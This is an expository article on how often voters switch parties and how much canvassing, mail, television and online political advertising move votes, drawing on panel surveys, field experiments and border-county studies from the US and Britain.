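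The rate was similar in 2024. For *Behind Trump's 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition*, Hartig, Keeter and colleagues (2025) used surveys of a Pew panel taken within a month of each presidential election, and checked official records to confirm that those who said they voted had done so. Trump kept 85% of his 2020 voters, while 11% did not vote and 4% chose someone else. Kamala Harris kept 79% of Joe Biden's voters, while 15% did not vote and 6% chose someone else. According to Pew Research Center's *How Changes in Turnout and Vote Choice Powered Trump's Victory in 2024*, 5% of Biden's voters switched to Trump and 3% of Trump's switched to Harris. Together, these switchers made up about 5% of the people who voted in both years.

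Between 2020 and 2024, nearly a quarter of eligible adults changed whether they voted or whom they voted for, but most of them had simply started or stopped voting. Such changes in turnout can easily be mistaken for voters switching parties. If 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans vote in one election, and 90 of the Democrats and 70 of the Republicans return for the next, the Democratic share rises from 50% to 56% even though nobody has switched.

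However, each Biden voter who switched to Trump changed the margin by two votes, while each one who stayed home changed it by one. A Washington Post analysis in the Daily Herald estimated that roughly 4 million Biden voters switched to Trump. It also found that Harris made up most of her losses to abstention with people who had not voted in 2020. Applying Pew's percentages to the 2020 result suggests that switching in both directions produced about 2 points of the 6-point swing to Trump, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 to 3 because Pew rounds its percentages.

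After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, analysts disagreed about how many voters had switched parties. In *Turnout and the uniform partisan swing*, Grossmann (2026) concluded that few people had changed their minds despite the Democrats' large gains, based partly on evidence from the analyst Lenny Bronner, a guest on his podcast. In *Turnout or persuasion?*, Bronner (2026) estimated that changes in who voted produced about 70% of the Democratic gain in 13 Senate races, and switching about a fifth. In Georgia, Texas and South Carolina, he estimated that switching accounted for about a third or more. These estimates come from a statistical model, and other reasonable assumptions would change the figures for individual states. By contrast, Ruy Teixeira wrote in AEI's *The Case of the Missing Trump Voters* (2026) that switching had undoubtedly "played a big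 role".

Party switching is hard to measure with surveys, because they rely on what people say they did two years earlier. Mesa (2026), in *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts*, reports a poll of about 79,500 people for the Associated Press and other news organisations. Among those who said they had backed Trump in 2024, 91% voted for Republican House candidates and 7% for Democrats. But 49% of those polled said they had backed Harris and only 44% said they had backed Trump, although Trump won in 2024. Either many of his voters stayed at home this time or some no longer admitted to having voted for him.

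Some Trump voters certainly did not admit having voted for him. The polling firm behind The Argument's *The Trump voters telling pollsters they never voted for him* had recorded people's votes just after the 2024 election, or when they later joined its panel. When it asked again, 6% of Trump's recorded voters did not say they had voted for him. Among those who disapproved of his presidency, it was almost one in four. This hides switchers, because someone who voted for Trump and then for a Democrat will look like a loyal Democrat if she now says she always opposed Trump. If 6 in every 100 of Trump's returning voters denied having backed him, and all 6 voted Democratic in 2026, the true rate of switching to the Democrats was nearly 13% instead of 7%. That is an upper limit, since some of those who denied it may have voted Republican again.

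A J.L. Partners poll, reported in Direct Message News' *Who actually stayed home in the midterms* (2026), gives a figure near that limit. It found that 35% of Trump's 2024 voters did not vote in 2026 and 8% switched to the Democrats, so about 12% of those who voted had switched. By its estimate, turnout still accounted for about two-thirds of the swing. These rates are not strictly comparable with those for 2020 to 2024, because voting for Congress is a different choice from voting for president, and some of these people may have split their votes in 2024 as well. Even so, 7% to 13% is much higher than the roughly 3% of Trump's returning voters who switched to Harris.

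### Countries with more parties

Voters switch far more in Britain. The British Election Study, which has surveyed voters since 1964, found that 32% changed party between the 2005 and 2010 elections, 43% between 2010 and 2015, and 33% between 2015 and 2017 (Andersen, 2019, *How many voters really switch parties in British elections?*). *The Most Disproportionate UK Election*, by Miori and Green, reports that volatility was also relatively low in 2019, but a larger share of voters switched in 2024 than at any other election the British Election Study had covered.

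In 2024, Labour's share of the vote rose by only 1.6 points, from 32.1% to 33.7%, but this small net change concealed a large amount of switching. Labour gained voters from the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats while losing others to the Liberal Democrats and the Greens. Other parties' totals changed a lot. Reform UK gained 12.3 points on the result of its predecessor, the Brexit Party, and many of its voters came from the Conservatives. The Electoral Reform Society's *Why are voters switching parties more than ever?* (2024) records that aggregate volatility, which measures changes in the parties' totals, also reached a new high.

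Andersen reports that about a quarter of British voters changed their minds even during the few weeks of the 2015 campaign, but no party gained much because they moved in all directions. In 2017 about 30% did, and this time Labour benefited. Nearly 40% of Labour's voters had begun the campaign undecided or intending to vote for someone else. Campaign messages may not have persuaded all of them, since some had probably supported Labour before and needed time to return.

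Cohen and colleagues compiled the widest collection of such data, covering 254 elections in 35 countries and more than half a million respondents. Their table for Britain in 2005 and 2010 includes people who did not vote. In 2005, 21.6% of the electorate chose Labour. In 2010, only 12.6 points of that share stayed with the party, while about 5.2 points went to other parties and 3.9 to not voting. Labour also gained 2.9 points from other parties and 3.5 from people who had not voted in 2005, so its share fell by less than 3 points even though it had lost about 9 points of its earlier support.

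The same table shows how much a measure of switching depends on the method. It implies that about 26% of people who voted in both years changed party, while the British Election Study puts the figure for the same two elections at 32%. One reason is that the table groups the small parties together, so a move from the Greens to UKIP does not count as a switch. Another is probably memory, since Cohen and colleagues use surveys that ask people after an election how they voted in it and in the previous one. They adjust the answers until every party's total matches the official result. This corrects for a general tendency to claim a vote for the winner, but it cannot identify the individuals who wrongly remember voting for the same party both times.

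British voters can switch parties without changing their opinions. Miori and Green found that many progressive voters in 2024 backed whichever of Labour and the Liberal Democrats had the better chance of beating the local Conservative. A Labour supporter who votes Liberal Democrat for that reason counts as a switcher, even though her opinion of both parties is the same. Britain also has more parties to choose from than the United States, and moving from Labour to the Greens is a smaller change than moving from Democrat to Republican. The rate of switching, whether high or low, is therefore a poor measure of how easily people are persuaded.

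### Who switches

People who pay little attention to politics change party most. In Pew's 2017 panel, among people who always voted and followed politics most of the time, only 5% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats switched to the other party. Among everyone else, 15% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats did. The 2020 study found the same pattern. In that study, 61% of consistent Republicans followed politics most of the time, but only 36% of current Republicans who had wavered did. Some of this gap may be survey error, because people who rarely think about parties are the most likely to answer questions about them carelessly.

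The link between age and switching differed by party. By March 2017, 23% of Republicans under 30 had become Democrats, compared with 7% of Republicans aged 65 or over. But only 9% of Democrats under 30 had become Republicans, a smaller share than among Democrats aged 50 to 64. In Griffin's panel, young Democrats were the most loyal of any age group in their party. It seems more likely that something about the Republican Party in those years put off young people in particular than that they were simply easier to persuade. If they were, the Democrats should have been losing them in large numbers too.

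People whose opinions clash with their party's positions are also more likely to leave it. Griffin used opinions people had given in 2012, before most of the switching, to avoid mistaking an effect of changing party for its cause. Republicans with very favourable views of immigration were 24 percentage points more likely to leave than those with very unfavourable views, and conservative Democrats were 26 points more likely to leave than liberal ones. The pattern in Britain is similar but weaker. Across the four elections from 2015 to 2024, PoliticsHome reports an average defection rate of 39% among "cross-pressured" voters, whose economic and social views pull them towards different parties, and 33% among the rest. Its 2024 data are based on how people said they intended to vote.

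Party identification sometimes lags behind the vote. About half of the people who voted for Barack Obama in 2012 and Trump in 2016 had called themselves Democrats in 2011. By July 2017, 22% still called themselves Democrats, while the share calling themselves Republicans had risen from 16% to 59%.

### From loyalty to resistance

Panel surveys record whether people changed party but not what anyone did to persuade them, so they cannot show that Americans stay loyal to their party because they resist persuasion. Several other explanations fit the same data.

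One explanation for why voters seldom change party is identity. Green, Palmquist and Schickler argue that belonging to a party is more like belonging to a religion than holding an opinion. People have a picture of what kinds of people are Democrats and Republicans, and they identify with the group that seems more like them. They still notice events and can think badly of their own party's president, much as a Catholic can disapprove of a pope and remain a Catholic. On this account, a good argument about taxes might change what people think about taxes, but it seldom changes their party because their attachment to it isn't mainly based on tax policy.

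Another explanation for the decline in party switching is that the parties have become easier to tell apart, to which Smidt attributes most of the fall in floating voters. He found that independents with little interest in politics now see differences between the candidates as clearly as committed partisans once did, and that people with no party leaning are as reliable in their support as strong partisans used to be. Someone who knows what both parties stand for and strongly prefers one has little reason to switch. That can make her hard to persuade, but she might reconsider quickly if the parties changed.

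Cohen and colleagues found evidence for the same conclusion in 156 elections across 18 West European countries. For each point by which the gap between the main left-wing and right-wing parties narrowed, on a scale where the largest gap was about 4, those parties lost a further 0.86 percentage points of the electorate to challengers such as Greens and the radical right (plausible range 0.19 to 1.55). Movement in the other direction may also have increased, so the net effect is less certain, but total switching clearly rose when the main parties moved closer together.

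Party loyalty also changes too quickly to be a fixed feature of human psychology. Party switching in the United States fell by about two-thirds within half a century. In Britain, it rose by 11 points between one pair of elections and the next, then fell by 10 points two years later. Evolved defences against manipulation could not have changed that quickly, but leaders, parties and issues did.

Party switching may also be rare because competing messages cancel out, or because few people have faced a serious attempt to change their party. The people who follow politics most closely are the least likely to switch. They may be resisting persuasion, but a committed Republican among them may also hear about politics mostly from other Republicans.

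People's opinions can change a great deal while their party stays the same, which is the most direct objection to treating party loyalty as evidence that people are hard to persuade. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz used panel surveys that had recorded people's views on a policy before it became prominent in a campaign. If voters choose politicians for their policies, those who disagree with their candidate should abandon him once they learn where he stands. Lenz found little sign of this. More often, people kept the candidate and adopted his position. For example, when George W. Bush campaigned in 2000 on letting workers invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market, supporters who learned of his position tended to adopt it. Voters did seem to judge politicians on their performance, especially on the economy, but much less on policy.

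Lenz's evidence is observational, so other influences could have moved some of those opinions. Some voters also keep their opinion and leave their party, as Griffin's pro-immigration Republicans did. But such voters were a minority, and loyalty can make those who stay easier to persuade, as long as the persuasion comes from their own side. A voter who has supported the same party for 30 years may have changed her mind about trade, Russia and deficits whenever its leaders did, but a panel survey that records only party would show no change.

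## What canvassing, mail and television advertising do to votes

Experiments inside real campaigns can test whether attempts to move voters succeed, which panel surveys cannot do. Kalla and Broockman drew on 40 earlier studies of American elections and nine of their own, and concluded that the best estimate of campaign contact's effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election is zero. This is the strongest evidence for the sceptics' claim that campaigns move few votes. However, the estimate covers only the effect of campaign contact on candidate choice in general elections, and studies of actual election results find that television advertising gains votes.

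### Forty earlier experiments

The 40 studies tested mail, phone calls, door-to-door canvassing, leaflets, and television and online adverts. Most assigned voters at random, and the rest used circumstances close to random assignment. Kalla and Broockman expressed every result as the effect on the candidate's vote share, in percentage points. Where they could, they used the complier effect, which is the effect on people the campaign actually reached. They left out effects on subgroups that researchers had chosen only after seeing the data.

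The 29 available estimates for contact in the last two months before a general election averaged 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. At that average, contact wins over about one voter in 800, and at the top of the interval about one in 175. Individual estimates ranged from −30 to +24 points, but the extreme ones came from very imprecise studies, and the overall spread was about what chance would produce. Kalla and Broockman heard of at least five experiments with null results that nobody had written up, so the published average is more likely to be too high than too low.

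However, the average depends heavily on one mail experiment, published by Alan Gerber in 2004, which found an effect of 0.01 points. It was far more precise than the others and, judging by the published intervals, carries about 70% of the weight. The other 28 estimates average about 0.4 points, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 1.2. That still rules out a large effect, but it is less convincing evidence that there is no effect.

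The evidence was weakest on conversations, which one might expect to persuade best. In the earlier studies of personal contact near an election, the average effect was −2 points, with a standard error of 1.7, so the true effect could easily have been anywhere from a one-point gain for the campaign to a five-point loss.

### Nine studies on the doorstep

To narrow that range, Kalla and Broockman partnered with Working America, a canvassing organisation affiliated with the American union federation AFL-CIO. They studied its canvassing in 2015 and 2016 through seven randomised experiments and two studies that compared changes in opinion among voters the canvassers had reached with changes among voters they had not.

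The experiments dealt with the problem of unanswered doors in three steps:

1. Working America invited voters by post to take an online survey. It asked dozens of questions on political, social and cultural subjects, so people would be unlikely to connect it with a later visit.
2. Canvassers visited the people who had answered. They began every conversation in the same way, and once they had identified the voter, they continued with either a political message or a placebo.
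3. Working America invited everyone it had reached, with either message, to take follow-up surveys in return for gift cards.

Both groups therefore consisted of people who had opened the door. In the political version, the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter and which candidate she preferred, then explained the candidates' records on that issue. The researchers combined the voter's later answers about her vote, her opinion of each candidate and sometimes which candidate she thought was best qualified into one index. The standard deviation of a vote in an evenly split race is 0.5, so they divided effects in standard deviations by two to get approximate percentage points.

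In the experiments that measured opinion in the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect was −0.005 SD, or about a quarter of a point in the direction opposite to the one intended, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Across all studies of personal contact near a general election, old and new, the average effect was 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

Incompetent canvassers are an unlikely explanation, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points before the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia. It also raised turnout in North Carolina in 2016 by nearly 2 points, more than canvassers usually achieve.

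### Early gains that fade

Campaigns did better when they contacted voters more than two months before a general election and researchers measured the effect immediately. The average effect was 2.1 points, although the interval (−0.2 to 4.5) just includes zero. Kalla and Broockman found four cases in which researchers had measured opinion again later. In three of them, the campaign had also tried the same method closer to the election.

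| Method and race | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured later | Late contact, measured soon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 pp | −0.7 pp | 1.6 pp |
| Television, Texas governor | 5.4 pp | −0.2 pp | 1.2 pp |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate seat | 5.9 pp | −0.2 pp | −0.8 pp |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | 5.8 pp | 1.9 pp | not tested |

Only the figures in the first column are statistically distinguishable from zero. But the table includes only cases with a clear early gain, which probably exaggerates the decline. If an early estimate is high partly by luck, it will tend to fall at the next measurement even if nobody changes their mind. In Ohio, canvassing for the Senate candidate in May and June 2016 had almost no effect even at first, and the same was true of the August canvassing on the presidential race.

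The Texas experiment is the best known of the four. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) studied about $2 million of television and radio advertising for Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign. In January 2006, they randomly chose when the television adverts would start and how many would run in each of 18 media markets. Meanwhile, pollsters interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day. The main advert showed Texan landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while Perry said how proud he was of the state.

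Perry's standing rose by 4.73 points in the weeks when the adverts ran, according to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials. The following week, the effect was −0.17 points. Radio had no significant effect. The heaviest television schedule cost about $3 million a week, or less than $5 for each voter it temporarily swayed. Gerber and colleagues thought the adverts had briefly brought favourable thoughts about Perry to mind without changing people's settled judgement of him.

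*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) measured how the effect of campaign adverts declined day by day. It matched about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 presidential campaign to the adverts that had run in each person's area. Half of the effect disappeared in about four days. The decline then slowed, and about 5% to 10% of the effect remained after six weeks, compared with the less than 0.1% that would have remained if it had kept halving every four days. Estimates of the half-life range from two to 11 days, depending on the curve used. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, adverts had larger effects at first, but these halved in one or two days and there was no detectable lasting effect.

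Hill and colleagues explain this by proposing that people form opinions in two ways. Most people who see an advert form a view from whatever they remember when asked, so the advert's effect ends when they forget it. A few adjust their overall judgement of the candidate as they watch, and that judgement can outlast their memory of the advert.

Advertising in January is a poor investment because its effects fade quickly, but even an effect that lasts four days can help a campaign that advertises just before the election. Hill and colleagues found that these short-lived effects influenced votes in county results from 2000. They estimated that about half of the advertising effect remaining on Election Day came from the final week. A campaign can also sustain the effect by continuing to advertise.

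### Finding the few who will move

Some attempts at persuasion close to a general election did seem to work. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its position. Many of them didn't realise that the state's Republican senator did not consistently support abortion rights. The group sent a leaflet correcting this only to the voters who shared its position, and their support for his opponent rose by 3.9 points (1.2 to 6.6). The leaflet did not go to opponents of abortion, who might have been put off by it.

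In Ohio and North Carolina in 2016, Working America used its earlier trials to estimate which voters responded best, then canvassed those voters in the last six weeks of the campaign. Among the people reached in Ohio, support for Hillary Clinton rose by about 2.8 points (0.3 to 5.2). But there was no clear gain in the Ohio Senate race, or in the presidential or Senate race in North Carolina. The average gain across the four races was about 0.9 points, which could easily be chance.

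The North Carolina trial also showed that it is hard to predict who will respond. Canvassers left leaflets attacking the Republican governor over the cost to the state of a law restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters moved towards his Democratic opponent, while white voters moved away. Working America had not expected this and responded by removing many white voters from its lists. The leaflets then appeared to add about 3.5 points, an effect just short of statistical significance.

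Kalla and Broockman warn that all these successes could be flukes. Among dozens of estimates, a few will look significant by chance, and the late results in Ohio and North Carolina did not come from random assignment. If the effects are real, they required an opponent with unusual or unpopular positions and an expensive search for persuadable voters. Most campaigns cannot use the Oregon method on a large scale, because most voters don't answer surveys.

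### Elections without party labels

Campaign contact has much clearer effects when voters can't tell from the ballot which side their party is on. Across 23 estimates from ballot measures, in which people vote directly on a policy, the average effect was 3.2 points (1.4 to 5.0). Twelve of these estimates came from a single study of mail, so the evidence is less varied than it might appear, but canvassing generally had positive effects too. In party primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, the average was 4.5 points, but this is much less certain (−1.4 to 10.4) because it is based on seven results that range from 0.4 to 42.

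The North Carolina canvassers attacked the governor and also left the same voters leaflets about a state Supreme Court race, in which the ballot showed no party labels. In the randomised trial, the effect was about 9 points in the court race and between 3 and 4 points in the governor's race, although both figures are imprecise.

The average effect of zero therefore applies to choices between a Democrat and a Republican shortly before an election, not to people's openness to argument in general. Debating basic income with a chatbot is closer to a ballot-measure campaign, so large effects in such experiments do not contradict the field experiments on candidates.

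### One more advert

Few field experiments have tested television adverts. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, reports 59 survey experiments on 49 political adverts with 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and November 2016, the researchers showed a new sample of Americans either one or two current presidential campaign adverts or an advert for car insurance, then asked for their opinions.

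On average, an advert moved people's opinion of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale in the intended direction, equivalent to about one viewer in 20 moving one step. This effect was statistically significant. The effect on voting intention was 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of the same size, so the true figure could be zero or as high as 2 points.

Coppock and colleagues found little sign that these small averages hid large effects on particular people. Attack adverts worked about as well as positive ones, and results were similar in competitive and safe states and among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Coppock and colleagues warn that a researcher who saw only the few striking results would invent theories to explain them. The most successful advert raised its target measure by 0.43 points, according to the paper's *Errata*, which correct an earlier figure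 of more than 0.5. With 59 attempts and samples of 1,000 or 2,000, a few results of that size can occur by chance.

The evidence that adverts all work equally well is weaker for votes. The estimated spread in their true effects on vote choice was 2 points, nearly three times the average effect. If that estimate is right, a few adverts could move 4 or 5% of viewers. But the test could not reliably distinguish this spread from sampling error, so it is unclear whether such adverts exist.

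Each experiment also measured the effect of one additional viewing in a year when many people had already seen a lot of adverts. If every viewing adds a little, a whole campaign could have a substantial effect. But the viewers were paid, and they answered before the effect had time to fade.

### Neighbours on either side of a television border

Election results record how people voted, but campaigns may advertise most where they already expect to do well, which makes it hard to tell whether the advertising won them votes. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) avoids this problem by comparing votes on either side of the borders between television markets.

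American regulators assign nearly every county to a single media market, usually centred on a large city, and cable companies must carry that market's local stations. Campaigns buy advertising for the whole market. Counties along a market's edge contain about 5% of its people on average, so they have little influence on how much advertising a campaign buys.

Fayette and Shelby are neighbouring rural counties in Illinois, each with about 22,000 people and similar incomes. Fayette is in the St. Louis television market, which also serves Missouri, a closely fought state in 2008. In the 60 days before that year's election, St. Louis stations carried thousands of presidential adverts, while stations in Shelby's market carried fewer than 20. Fayette residents saw far more adverts largely because of where the boundary between the two markets happened to run.

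One of the two counties might still always have been more Republican, so Spenkuch and Toniatti compare changes. Their model is

y = α + μ + φ × Ads + controls + error

where y is the election result in a given county and year, α is that county's usual leaning, and μ is anything that affected both neighbours that year. The remaining effect of advertising is φ. Suppose the Democratic margin rises by 3 points in one county and 2.5 in its neighbour, and the first saw 22 more Democratic adverts per person than usual relative to the second. The model attributes the extra half-point to the adverts.

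Spenkuch and Toniatti studied television advertising in the 2004, 2008 and 2012 presidential elections. When the average adult saw about 22 more adverts for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's margin grew by about 0.5 percentage points, equivalent to gaining 0.25 points in vote share. The persuasion rate was at most 1.1%. They contrast this with an estimate of 11.6% for the arrival of Fox News on local cable, which exposed people to far more than a few dozen short adverts.

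The method works only if no other difference between neighbouring counties changed at the same time as the advertising. The researchers could not prove this, but the counties' measured characteristics explained less than 1% of the differences in advertising, and later advertising did not appear to predict earlier election results. The results apply most directly to people living near these borders, who are mainly rural.

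### Larger effects further down the ballot

In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) applied the border method to more than 4,500 contests between 2000 and 2018. They also ran a version that included every county with advertising data. The table shows how much a candidate's vote share rose when her side broadcast 100 more adverts than her opponent's in the last two months before the election.

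| Office | All counties | Border counties |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.027 pp | 0.018 pp |
| Senate | 0.055 pp | 0.038 pp |
| Governor | 0.087 pp | 0.055 pp |
| House of Representatives | 0.091 pp | 0.084 pp |
| State attorney general | 0.260 pp | 0.192 pp |
| State treasurer | 0.337 pp | 0.352 pp |

A simple comparison between counties would have given an effect of 0.158 points in presidential races, nearly nine times the border estimate. The border estimate is still above zero, and the effect is much larger for lower offices.

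The likely reason is that voters know less about candidates for those offices. In surveys, 15% of people could not say how liberal or conservative the presidential candidates were, compared with 37% for Senate candidates and 47% for House candidates. A voter who has heard little about a candidate for state treasurer may get most of her information from an advert. Advertising reduced the share of "don't know" answers most in races for lower offices.

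Researchers disagree about whether adverts change minds or change who votes. Spenkuch and Toniatti studied registered voters living within 25 kilometres of a border between television markets. On the side with about 20 more pro-Democratic adverts per person, turnout among registered Democrats was nearly 2 percentage points higher relative to Republicans. Spenkuch describes this in Kellogg Insight's *To Rally Your Base, Buy Air Time* as "getting your own supporters off the couch and to the polls". Total turnout hardly changed, which suggests that the adverts brought out one side while discouraging the other.

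Sides and colleagues found no such pattern in their border counties. If adverts for a Senate candidate brought more Democrats to the polls, other Democrats on the same ballot should have benefited, but they did not. Adverts also improved people's opinions of Senate and House candidates. The evidence of persuasion is good for these lower races but weaker for presidential races, because advertising had no detectable effect on how warmly people felt about the presidential candidates in the largest set of surveys. Some of the presidential effect may therefore be mobilisation.

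### What an average of zero leaves room for

The television studies and the field experiments are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. A gain of 0.25 points in vote share lies within Kalla and Broockman's interval of −0.29 to 0.55. An experiment without an earlier survey would need about 1.25 million people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. The border studies can detect it because they use official results from thousands of county pairs.

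Most field experiments also test a single mailing, call or visit, whereas the border studies measure the effect of a difference in advertising that builds up over two months. A gain of 0.25 points over 22 viewings is about a hundredth of a point per viewing. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that many effects too small for their experiments to detect could still matter when added together.

Researchers have not settled how much of the effect of early advertising lasts until election day. Sides and colleagues found that summer adverts had no effect on the result, which fits with rapid decay, but that September and October adverts mattered about equally. If the effect had a half-life of four days, the October adverts would matter much more. Campaigns that advertise heavily in one month may also do so in the next, which would make the effects of the two months hard to separate.

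Winning votes through an advertising lead is expensive. Sides and colleagues put the cost at about $365 per vote in presidential races, $200 for the Senate and $125 for governor. The Texas experiment's figure of less than $5 was for changing what people told a pollster that week. A $10 million advantage in one state could gain a presidential candidate about 27,000 votes, which Sides and colleagues calculate would have been enough to tip five states in 2016, including Michigan and Wisconsin. But opponents usually match each other's spending, so leads that large are uncommon. Moving from an extreme disadvantage in presidential advertising to an equally extreme advantage would change a candidate's vote share by only about half a percentage point.

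All of these results come from elections in 2018 or earlier. Growing partisanship may have made voters harder to persuade since then, although Sides and colleagues found no decline in the effect of presidential adverts over the years they studied.

Almost any effect can be decisive in a close enough race. One of the canvassing experiments in Kalla and Broockman's collection took place partly in a Pennsylvania state legislative district where about 23,000 people voted and, according to their appendix, 28 votes separated the candidates. The margin was 0.12 percentage points, so a shift of just over 0.06 points in vote share could have changed the winner. A simple survey experiment would need about 22 million people to detect an effect that small.

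## What online advertising and targeted messages achieve

A campaign that advertises online can choose which people see its adverts, whereas a television station shows the same advert to everyone watching. Researchers can use the same tools to pick people at random, so online experiments can be large enough to detect effects of less than a percentage point. Two very large ones took place during the 2020 American presidential election. One showed people a campaign's adverts in addition to those they already saw, and measured whether they voted. The other removed political adverts and measured both whether people voted and whom they voted for.

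### Two million voters, eight months of adverts

In the eight months before the 2020 election, the left-leaning non-profit Acronym spent $8.9 million on online adverts against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely fought states. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) used voter records to estimate the adverts' effect on turnout.

Acronym aimed its adverts at people who knew or cared little about politics and to whom a statistical model had given a middling "Trump support score", between 30 and 70. It showed no adverts to a randomly chosen group of them. The others, if Facebook could find their accounts, saw Acronym's adverts 754 times on average. With so much exposure, the experiment is hardly open to one pollster's earlier complaint that field experiments on advertising are like testing whether a single potato chip affects someone's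 health.

Turnout was 54.6% in both groups. The estimated effect was −0.06 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.17. This average seems to combine small effects in opposite directions. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people with scores of 30 to 40, who leaned towards Biden, and fell by 0.3 points among those with scores of 60 to 70, who leaned towards Trump. The difference between the two effects is only just statistically significant.

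These figures are changes in turnout, although a Phys.org article, *Study of massive 2020 digital ad campaign to impact US presidential race* (2023), reported them as a 0.4% rise in votes for Biden and a 0.3% fall in votes for Trump. Aggarwal and colleagues did not know whom anyone voted for, so their results do not capture people who would have voted anyway and switched from Trump to Biden. They also cannot tell whether the Trump leaners who stayed at home had come to think worse of him or had just lost enthusiasm. Acronym designed its campaign to persuade people, but the experiment provides little evidence of how many it persuaded.

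The experiment shows that turnout is expensive to change. Acronym spent about $2.68 on each of the 3.3 million people it targeted. If it spent the same on every group, the 0.4-point gain among Biden leaners cost about $670 per extra voter, and some of those extra voters may have voted for Trump. The results exclude everyone over 55 because Acronym had lost part of its records. They also measure only the effect of adding Acronym's adverts to a campaign that already had a great deal of advertising. According to the *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Acronym accounted for 0.68% of Facebook advertising spending on federal races between February and election day.

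*Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports three randomised trials of adverts urging people to register to vote. The adverts reached many people and drew relatively high engagement, but did not measurably raise registration among the groups they were meant for.

### Taking the adverts away

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, measured effects on candidate choice as well as turnout. They worked with Meta, which owns both platforms but could not block the results. For the last six weeks of the 2020 campaign, Meta replaced all political adverts in the feeds of some randomly chosen participants with other adverts. Another group on Facebook lost only the "list-targeted" adverts, which campaigns direct at people on a list they upload, at visitors to their websites, or at users who resemble either.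 The study included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, who knew that it might change their feeds but not that it concerned advertising.

Removing the adverts had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarisation, donations or opinions of the candidates. The estimates for opinions of Trump are precise enough to rule out effects above 0.024 SD. Those for turnout rule out effects above about 0.7 percentage points. (The paper prints this as 0.0069 "percentage points", but its cost calculations treat such figures as proportions.)

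The result for votes is less conclusive because it rules out only changes of more than about 2.7 points in Trump's margin over Biden, and a two-point change would decide many elections. In the group that lost only list-targeted adverts, Trump's margin rose by 2.7 points, which would suggest that those adverts had been helping Biden. Allcott and colleagues think this was probably chance. Removing all the adverts, including the list-targeted ones, had no such effect, and the change appeared mainly among people who would have seen few adverts anyway. It was also not statistically significant after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

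The average Facebook user who kept the adverts saw 23 political ones a week, almost three times as many as Americans saw on television in earlier presidential campaigns. But most of them had little chance of changing a vote. About 92% of the partisan presidential adverts that Democrats saw were for their own side, as were 66% of those that Republicans saw. Undecided voters saw fewer political adverts than people who had made up their minds. 46% of the presidential adverts asked for donations, while only 26% tried to persuade. The experiment therefore measured the effect of the adverts as the 2020 campaigns used them, and a campaign that spent all its money on persuading undecided people might achieve more.

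### The price of a vote

Even an effect too small to detect can be worth paying for if adverts are cheap enough. Allcott and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the price per "net vote", meaning a one-vote change in a candidate's margin, so a voter who switches from the opponent counts twice. Because the experiment removed both sides' adverts together, the researchers assume that an advert for the other party cancels out one for the user's own party.

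1. Over the six weeks, the average Facebook user saw 55 more presidential adverts for her own party than for the other.
2. At $25.10 per thousand views, those adverts cost about $1.39.
3. Seeing the adverts instead of none gained her party an estimated 0.020 net votes per person.

The cost per net vote is therefore $1.39 ÷ 0.020, or about $70. Allcott and colleagues quote $170 per vote for television advertising, from Spenkuch and Toniatti's study of neighbouring counties.

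But the confidence interval around the 0.020 estimate runs from −0.002 to 0.042. At the top of that range, a net vote cost about $33, and at the bottom, the adverts lost votes. The cost per vote also depends on which adverts count as presidential. Under a narrower definition, the extra adverts cost only 54 cents per person, or $27 per net vote.

Allcott and colleagues compare their result with five earlier experiments on online adverts in the United States, Mexico and Germany. None of the six estimates is clearly different from zero on its own, but five are positive. Their average, with more weight on the more precise estimates, is about 0.4 net votes per 1,000 views, with an interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. That average depends mostly on the 2020 experiment, and other researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished. Even so, online political adverts are more likely to have a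 tiny effect than none.

### A check from commercial advertising

Barnes's readers disagreed about whether adverts for yoghurt or washing powder do much better than political adverts. One might expect them to if political adverts achieve little because voters are loyal to their parties.

In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021), the economists Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman estimated the effect of television advertising on sales of 288 brands of packaged consumer goods. For a typical brand, doubling the advertising would raise sales by only about 1%. For more than 80% of the brands, slightly more advertising would have cost more than the extra sales earned.

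The effects of online adverts are often too small for companies to measure. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Randall Lewis and Justin Rao examined 25 large experiments by American retailers and brokerages. The typical confidence interval for the return on advertising spending was more than 100 percentage points wide. A company with such a result could not tell whether it had lost half its money or made a 50% profit.

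Customers' spending varies so much that an advert's effect on it is hard to detect. Suppose the average customer spends $7, with a standard deviation of $70, and an advert raises that average by 35 cents, or 5%. The advert could be very profitable if it costs a few cents per person, but an experiment would need about 1.25 million customers to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

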